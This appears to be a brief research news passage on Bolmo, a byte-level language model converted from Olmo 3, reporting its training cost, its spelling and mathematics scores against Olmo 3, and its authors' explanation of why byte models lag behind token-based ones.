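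Converting Olmo 3 into the byte-level model Bolmo took less than 1% of a typical pre-training budget. Bolmo scored 75.1% on tests of spelling and characters, against 56.0% for Olmo 3, helped by extra training on such tasks. Its mathematics score fell from 55.3% to 48.9%. Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap between the models to the additional training in general, not to the use of bytes.

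They wrote in December 2025 that all leading language models still relied exclusively on multi-letter tokens. They attributed this to researchers mostly training byte models from scratch, an approach that cannot keep pace with the investment in ordinary models.
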